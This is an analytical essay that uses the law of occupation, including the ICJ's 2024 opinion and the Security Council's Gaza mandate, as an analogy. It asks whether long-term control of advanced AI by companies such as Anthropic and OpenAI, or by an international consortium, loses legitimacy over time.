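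The case for consistency starts with the Court's decision to leave the arrangements for ending Israel's presence to the General Assembly and the Security Council. A staged withdrawal under international supervision is one such arrangement. The Court also refused to let *the occupying power* attach conditions to Palestinian self-determination, but here the Council was setting them. The judges also did not assess Israel's response to the attack of 7 October 2023, which is why most of its troops are in Gaza.

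The first difficulty is that Israel helps set the milestones for its own withdrawal and can, in practice, keep out the police who would help meet those milestones. The Council did not give the Board the power to overrule Israel.

The Independent's *UN Security Council approves Trump’s plan authorising a stabilisation force in Gaza* quotes the Council as saying that conditions "may finally be in place" for a credible path to self-determination and statehood once the Palestinian Authority has made reforms and rebuilding has advanced. If the right to self-determination is inalienable, it cannot depend on such reforms. Sierra Leone voted for the resolution, but its delegate insisted that the Council could not "extinguish, suspend or condition" the right to a State.

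The perimeter is the hardest part to defend legally. If the resolution authorises it, Israel now has a legal basis for part of its presence, which it lacked in July 2024. Council decisions normally prevail over other treaty duties, but most lawyers think they cannot override a peremptory norm such as self-determination. It is therefore safest to read the resolution narrowly, as accepting that some Israeli troops would stay for a time while other forces took over, but not as giving Israel a right to stay until it alone decides that it is safe. The wording also allows a broader reading.

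### A mandate that expires and an occupation that does not

The Center for Israel Education, an American organisation, describes the plan as essentially a trusteeship over Gaza. The trusteeship has an end date, unlike the occupation it is supposed to replace.

The Board's authority expires at the end of 2027 unless the Council extends it. An extension needs nine votes, and Russia or China could veto it, so they can ask for something in return, such as a larger role for the Palestinian Authority. The occupation has no end date and continues if nobody acts. Its opponents need nine votes and no veto for the Council to act against it, and the United States can block them. An end date therefore means that an arrangement's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win over the Council, even if the arrangement is no better or worse for the people who live under it.

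An end date can also become a formality. In 1978 the Council sent a peacekeeping force to southern Lebanon for six months, then kept renewing its mandate for 48 years. It set a final date of 31 December 2026 only when the United States lost patience with the force. Even so, the need for renewal gave the United States an opportunity to end the mission. The occupation of the West Bank never comes up for renewal, so nobody has had a similar opportunity there.

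In Gaza, however, the Council set an end date for the Board's mandate when it should have set one for the Israeli army's presence. If the mandate expires while Hamas is still armed, the international administrators must leave but the Israeli army stays. Opponents of the plan may therefore gain by waiting, whether they are Hamas members hoping to keep their weapons or Israeli ministers who want settlements in Gaza. Mladenov reportedly warned Netanyahu in late November 2026 that the Board might hand back its mandate if Israel kept blocking the plan, according to Fakti's *Nikolay Mladenov Calls on Israel to Stop Strikes in Gaza*. That threat would put more pressure on Israel if its permission to stay ended on the same day as the Board's mandate.

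### How much has the opinion changed?

Many of the measures since 2024, including the arms embargoes and most of the recognitions of Palestine, came after two years of war in Gaza, and governments might well have taken them without the Court's opinion.

Ireland offers better evidence, because there the opinion gave a willing government a legal argument it had lacked. The government had resisted Black's bill for years, mainly because its lawyers thought that EU law did not allow a national trade ban. After the Court said that States must take steps to prevent trade that maintains the occupation, the government reconsidered and concluded that it could rely on the public policy exception.

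The opinion has also changed what diplomats argue about. Imseis had complained that the United Nations condemned Israel's conduct but paid little attention to whether its presence was lawful. Two months after the opinion, Switzerland called the occupation illegal when explaining an abstention. Such a small change in wording can matter in later cases, because a minister who has called the presence unlawful will find it harder to defend a contract that supports it.

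The opinion has not slowed settlement expansion, and the army has not begun to leave the West Bank. In October 2026, the UN recorded more settler attacks and similar incidents there than in any other month since its records began in 2006. Israel has had little reason to comply. The Court cannot enforce its opinion, the Security Council will not do so while the United States can use its veto, and other States have so far stopped very little trade by value.

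## Does indefinite control of advanced AI lose legitimacy over time?

Suppose a company builds an AI system that can design new medicines and new viruses. It keeps the system to itself because releasing it would be dangerous, and it promises to use the system for everyone's benefit. Ten years later, the company still decides who may use the system and says the danger has not passed.

A company, State or consortium with indefinite control of advanced AI is a steward of that AI, and it has something in common with an occupying power. The people affected did not choose it, it says it acts for their good, and it usually judges for itself whether its control is still needed. The judges and scholars who developed the law of occupation were not writing about AI, so the comparison is only an analogy. It concerns legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept the steward's control,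 and does not make that control unlawful.

No developer is a steward in the full sense today, because several companies build very capable AI and compete for customers. The comparison would be much closer if one of them gained a lead nobody could match, or if governments agreed to allow only one project.

### How would control end under existing plans?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing for its stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders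 generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.

The founders' special share has no expiry date, but they can lose it by leaving. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The Trust can continue after the founders have gone. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but gives no end date for the Trust itself. Two of the founding trustees have since finished their terms, as Anthropic announced when it introduced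 a new trustee, and the Trust's authority did not change when they left.

OpenAI's 2018 charter offers a different kind of exit. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. AGI usually means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people can. The promise sets a real condition for giving up the lead, but OpenAI would decide whether the other project qualified, and control would pass to another developer. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has supervised OpenAI's business, with the power to appoint its board and remove board members, but the restructuring did not set an end date for the foundation's authority.

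A draft treaty by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, does include a fixed date. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine countries, led by the United States, build AGI together and stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless it approves. The treaty would be interim, and its members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The fixed date matters because governments could argue for years about whether AGI had arrived.

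The weakness is in the voting rules, which would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes and require two-thirds for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. If replacing the interim terms counted as an amendment, the United States could block any replacement it disliked. The draft also attaches no consequence to missing the deadline. Forethought calls the proposal tentative and admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It accepts this because it thinks the likely alternative is control by one country.

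Forethought took the idea of interim terms from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 under agreements that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. In return, the United States had to convene talks on permanent terms. Those talks began in 1969 and led to new agreements, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The American company that had managed the system handed over that role by 1979.

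Intelsat shows that a dominant State can agree to give up control and then do so, although American negotiators had wanted the interim stage to last as long as possible. But everyone involved expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was promising to share a position it thought it would lose. A lead in AI could grow, since a developer can use a system that is good at AI research to build the next one. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make a similar agreement if it expects its dominance to increase.

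Control could last much longer under a proposal from moral philosophy. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction, it should spend a "long reflection" working out what kind of future it wants before it does anything irreversible. This could prevent a terrible mistake made in haste, but somebody would have to prevent irreversible acts in the meantime, and Ord sets no date for the reflection to end. A steward could justify keeping control for centuries by saying that the reflection was unfinished.

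### A justified start gives no lasting title

A State that captures territory while defending itself does not gain sovereignty over it. The same reasoning applies to a consortium that stops a dangerous AI system from spreading. Its success is a reason to trust its judgement about that danger, but not to let it decide, twenty years later, which diseases the system should work on or which countries should receive the results. The danger justified the much narrower power to keep the system away from people who would misuse it.

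A developer's best reply is that it made the system. A company that trains a model with its own money, chips and staff owns that model, whereas an occupying army never owned the land it patrols. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving AGI with one or more companies, encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them, and reducing the risk of expropriation. There is also a safety argument for respecting ownership, since a company that expects a government to confiscate its best model has a reason to hide how good the model is.

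Owning a model entitles a company to sell it, but doesn't by itself entitle the company to impose risks on other people. A company that owns a dam can charge for the electricity, but it may not decide alone how much flood risk the town downstream should bear. Anthropic similarly says of its own industry that a customer can negotiate with an AI company, but the general public has no contract with the company and so no way to charge it for the harm they suffer.

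The claim therefore carries over to a steward's authority over other people, but not to its property. It is strongest where a consortium forbids everyone else to build a comparable system. The members have that power because they can punish or exclude anyone who disobeys, not because they trained a model. A good reason for imposing the ban in the first year does not entitle them to keep it.

### Time alone is not the wrong

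The International Court of Justice held that the length of an occupation does not by itself change its legal status. Almost the same principle applies to the legitimacy of controlling advanced AI. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia have held the last known stocks of smallpox virus since the 1980s, and the World Health Organization's members have repeatedly postponed destroying them. Some scientists want the stocks destroyed, but the virus is as dangerous as it was at the start, and hardly anyone thinks other laboratories should now hold it just because forty years have passed.

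A steward can also lose its legitimacy quickly by abusing its position. For example, a company with an unreleased system that is exceptionally good at hacking could use it in the first month to read the emails of legislators drafting a law to regulate the company.

Control still becomes harder to give up the longer it lasts. If training large models outside the consortium were banned for twenty years, most engineers elsewhere would never have built one. Hospitals, banks and tax offices would have designed their work around the consortium's system. Even a government that wanted to share control would find few people able to take it on, much as decades of settlement and road building make it harder for an occupying army to leave. The steward could then say that nobody else was competent to run the system, which might be true, but only because of its own ban.

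So the number of years is a poor test of legitimacy. A more useful test is what the steward did in that time, especially whether it trained other people to take over or made itself harder to replace.

### The justification has to hold continuously

Lynk and Judge Charlesworth both thought an occupying power's justification for staying becomes harder to sustain over time. A steward of AI would likewise need a current reason for keeping control, because the original danger may no longer justify it.

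A simple case is a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its developer might at first let only the firms that maintain widely used programs use its full abilities, so that they can repair flaws before criminals find them. This is a good reason for some months, but it gets weaker once the firms have made most of the repairs, and weaker still if a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone. If the developer keeps restricting access after that, it needs a different reason, beyond the fact that it has always done so.

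Unlike most reasons for an occupation, the danger from AI may grow. Each new model can do things the last one could not, so a steward could honestly report every three years that the danger had grown. A test based only on whether a serious danger remained might never require the steward to give up any control.

The Court's treatment of settlements suggests a better test. Israel could not justify restrictions on Palestinians by pointing to the safety of settlements it had no right to build. Similarly, a steward should not be able to keep its position by pointing to the danger of a system it chose to build, unless it had a good reason to build it.

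A company in a race has a possible reason not to pause, which is that its rivals would build the system anyway. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's core business plan is to use its AI to improve its AI. In his reading, Anthropic claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals, and would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. This argument has some force as long as the rivals exist, but a consortium that has banned all its rivals cannot use it. Forethought wants a monopoly on AGI partly so that the project has room to slow down or pause, and having that room also removes the usual excuse for not pausing.

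Deciding what counts as a good enough justification is also difficult. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in choosing how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says in the same article that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. A company that chooses its own measure can usually find one it meets, and an occupying power that assesses its own security needs has the same advantage.

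### What would it mean to turn custody into ownership?

The 2024 Opinion found Israel's presence unlawful largely because Israel had annexed land it was only supposed to administer. It is less obvious what the equivalent conduct would be in the control of AI.

A steward comes close to annexing an AI system when it uses control it holds for everyone's safety to make its own position permanent. A consortium would do this if it deleted the end date from its founding treaty, or bought up the supply of advanced chips so that nobody else could ever run the system. Training the AI to obey the consortium's members against everyone else would be an even clearer case. Under Forethought's draft, members could set limits on the values developers give the AI, and these should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. Earning money from the system is not enough to count as annexation.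 Anthropic, for example, argues that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models, and that commercial success helps pay for them.

The steward's motives would often be mixed, as an occupier's are, and Milanovic's predominant-purpose test could help here too. One could ask whether the steward would still want exclusive control if the danger disappeared, but it is easier to judge its purpose by who benefits. For example, if a ban on outside training is meant to prevent the spread of dangerous systems, it should not need an exception for the members' own drug companies.

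Anthropic's structure partly guards against people keeping control for money, because neither the founders' special share nor the Trust's share carries any right to profits. The founders do have a financial interest in the company, though they have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But money is only one reason to keep control, and a founder who sincerely believes that nobody else can be trusted with the technology may keep it longer than one who only wants to be rich.

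Judged by this claim alone, a company that openly builds AI for profit would do better than one that promises to act for humanity, simply because it has no such promise to betray. That is a good reason not to rely on this test alone. People affected by advanced AI have reason to worry about the company that controls it, whether or not that company has published a statement of values.

Forfeiting control would also have to work differently for AI. When an occupying army leaves, the people of the territory take over its government. An AI system has no equivalent rightful owner, because it affects nearly everyone, and they have no common institution that could run it. If a dishonest steward had to publish its model, the main beneficiaries might be criminals. A court that finds a trustee stealing from a child's inheritance appoints another trustee. Likewise, a steward that abuses its position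 should lose control to a more accountable body, while the system stays secure.

### A consortium that keeps renewing

In a hypothetical case, nine governments take over the leading AI models after a near-disaster with an engineered virus. They pool their chips, forbid anyone else to train comparable systems and say they will keep control for three years, "until safe". They renew the arrangement in years 3, 9 and 15.

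| Claim | Question at each renewal | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A justified start gives no lasting title | Has anyone outside the consortium agreed to another term? | Votes by non-member countries, and whether they could have refused without losing access to AI |
| Time alone is not the wrong | What have the members done with the years since the last renewal? | Progress on safeguards; how many outside teams could run or test the system |
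| The justification must hold continuously | Would wider access still cause serious harm, and could a milder restriction prevent it? | Results from independent testers; trials in which a few outside institutions get access |
| Custody must not become ownership | Who gains from the restriction, and can anyone still replace the members? | Profits, changes to the treaty, control of chips, and whose orders the AI follows |

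In year 3, independent testers report that the system still gives untrained people workable instructions for making a dangerous virus. Most firms that make DNA to order do not check what customers order. The governments have a strong case for renewal, but they should use the renewal to define "safe". They could, for instance, promise wider access once nearly all DNA firms screen their orders and testers have tried for a year to get dangerous instructions from the system and failed. If they leave the word undefined, nobody will be able to tell in year 9 whether they have kept their promise.

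By year 9, both conditions have been true for two years. But in year 7 the consortium built a much more powerful system that can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself, and the governments now cite this system as the reason to renew. Their justification for restricting the first system has gone, so they should open it to outsiders. Whether they can justify restricting the new one depends partly on why they built it. If they had good evidence that a country outside the treaty was secretly close to building its own, they may have needed it for defence. If they wanted faster economic growth, they are justifying their control with a danger they created. Releasing the system would still be reckless, but it would be fair to give the countries they endangered a real share in controlling it.

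In year 15 the testers again advise against release, and they may well be right. But the nine governments have made their voting shares permanent, their companies sell medicines the restricted system designed, and the last university laboratory outside the consortium able to check the testers' work has closed. A tenth country asked to join in year 12, and the members refused without saying what it would have to do to qualify.

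At this point the danger justifies keeping the system locked away, but it no longer justifies leaving it with these nine governments. An occupying power in a similar position might have to withdraw. The consortium should instead have to admit new members, give up its commercial privileges and let others decide on the next renewal. The case against the consortium does not depend on how long it has held control. If the governments had spent those fifteen years training outside inspectors and had admitted every country that met published conditions, a renewal in year 15 could be more legitimate than the one in year 3.

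### Where the comparison breaks down

No rule like the ban on conquest prevents a company from owning a powerful technology indefinitely, and companies do keep valuable secrets for decades. If a State used advanced AI to seize territory or overthrow a foreign government, existing law would apply to the attack, not to how long the State had controlled the AI.

There is also no court that could give an opinion on a private company's overall right to control its AI, as the ICJ did on Israel's occupation. National courts can hear particular claims, such as one from a person injured by a product, but they have a much smaller role in supervising a steward's mission. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique from before the company's listing, quotes a passage by the Trust's designers on who can enforce its terms. They name the company and groups of stockholders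 who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. They do not name members of the public who think the trustees have neglected humanity's interests.

Users can often leave, which is probably the most important difference at present. A dissatisfied customer can cancel a subscription and use another company's model, whereas a resident of Hebron cannot choose a different army. This competition puts pressure on developers even without a court. It does less for people who were never customers, such as a translator who loses her work to AI or a patient whose hospital has to close after an AI-assisted cyberattack. It would also disappear under a monopoly. Forethought's draft treaty would make it very hard for a country to leave, because a country that trained a large model without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

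The risk of early release, however, is a reason to give a steward more time than an occupying power. An army that withdraws too soon can return, though with terrible harm, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can never get every copy back. Keeping control for two years too long will often do less damage than releasing a dangerous system two years too early.

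This is a strong argument against immediate release, but stewards could easily stretch it too far. Exclusive control can also become irreversible if the steward uses its system to make sure that nobody can challenge it. And while the argument supports caution about the system, it doesn't justify refusing to share decisions, because letting thirty countries vote on when to release a model does not itself release the model.

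The analogy with occupation suggests that a steward of advanced AI should not be the only judge of whether it is needed, especially once it has prevented anyone else from offering an alternative. The analogy gives no grounds for calling a private developer's control unlawful.

### End dates, outside review and a rising burden of proof

When an arrangement has an end date, as the Board of Peace's mandate in Gaza does, its supporters must win approval to continue it. The requirement only helps if people outside the arrangement have a say in the renewal. If the nine governments in the example vote among themselves every six years, the end date does little to limit their control.

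The harder question is what should happen if the date arrives without an agreement. Automatic release could be disastrous, and a steward could use that threat to win every vote. Automatic extension would reward members who delay the talks. A better default would redistribute votes and leave the system where it is. For example, the treaty could say that if there are no new terms by 2045, the largest member's share falls to 40 per cent, as the American share did at Intelsat, and countries outside the founding group gain enough votes to block major decisions. The dominant member would then have a reason to negotiate before the deadline. Members would have to agree on this early, while the most powerful one still needed the others' chips and engineers.

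A steward also knows far more about its system than anyone it has to convince, and outside review addresses that problem. Anthropic's Trust is a form of review, and its trustees' lack of financial interest is a strength. But according to Anthropic, the trustees choose new trustees themselves, in consultation with the company. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors. The Trust also nominates a fourth, who could have the deciding vote, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that appointment. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely as they wish for as long as enough of them stay, and thinks that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust is therefore better understood as an internal check than as outside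 supervision.

Forethought would add physical checks. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, two-thirds of the members would have to agree to unlock it, and each member's leaders could shut down the project's data centres. These checks would make it much harder for the United States to seize the project, but they would not help countries outside the founding group, because nine governments that distrust one another can still agree to exclude everyone else.

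Reviewers for a consortium would need to owe their jobs to countries outside it and have direct access to the system. Their task should also be narrow. They can report whether the system still gives out instructions for making a virus, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the world should accept in return for better medicines. Every reviewer is another person who might leak or sell what they have seen. A small permanent team in a secure building would therefore be safer than frequent visits by large delegations, though the consortium could win it over more easily.

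A rising burden of proof is the remedy closest to Lynk's view of occupation, since he would make an arrangement harder to continue as it ages. Anthropic's arrangement instead becomes harder to change. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's designers explain that the need for commitment increases as the company's technology becomes more powerful. This makes sense as protection against investors who want quick profits. It is also compatible with Lynk's approach, because a company could protect its trustees from stockholders and still require them to justify themselves to outsiders.

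For the consortium, a rising burden could mean that renewal needs the support of half the non-member countries in year 3, two-thirds in year 9 and three-quarters in year 15. But the danger may be greatest in year 15, when just over a quarter of those countries could block a renewal that the world badly needed. They might do so to extract money, or because one powerful country had bribed them. That risk would be unacceptable if a failed vote opened the system to everyone. It is easier to accept if a failed vote only changes who controls the system, because a hostile minority could then force the nine governments to share power but not to release anything.
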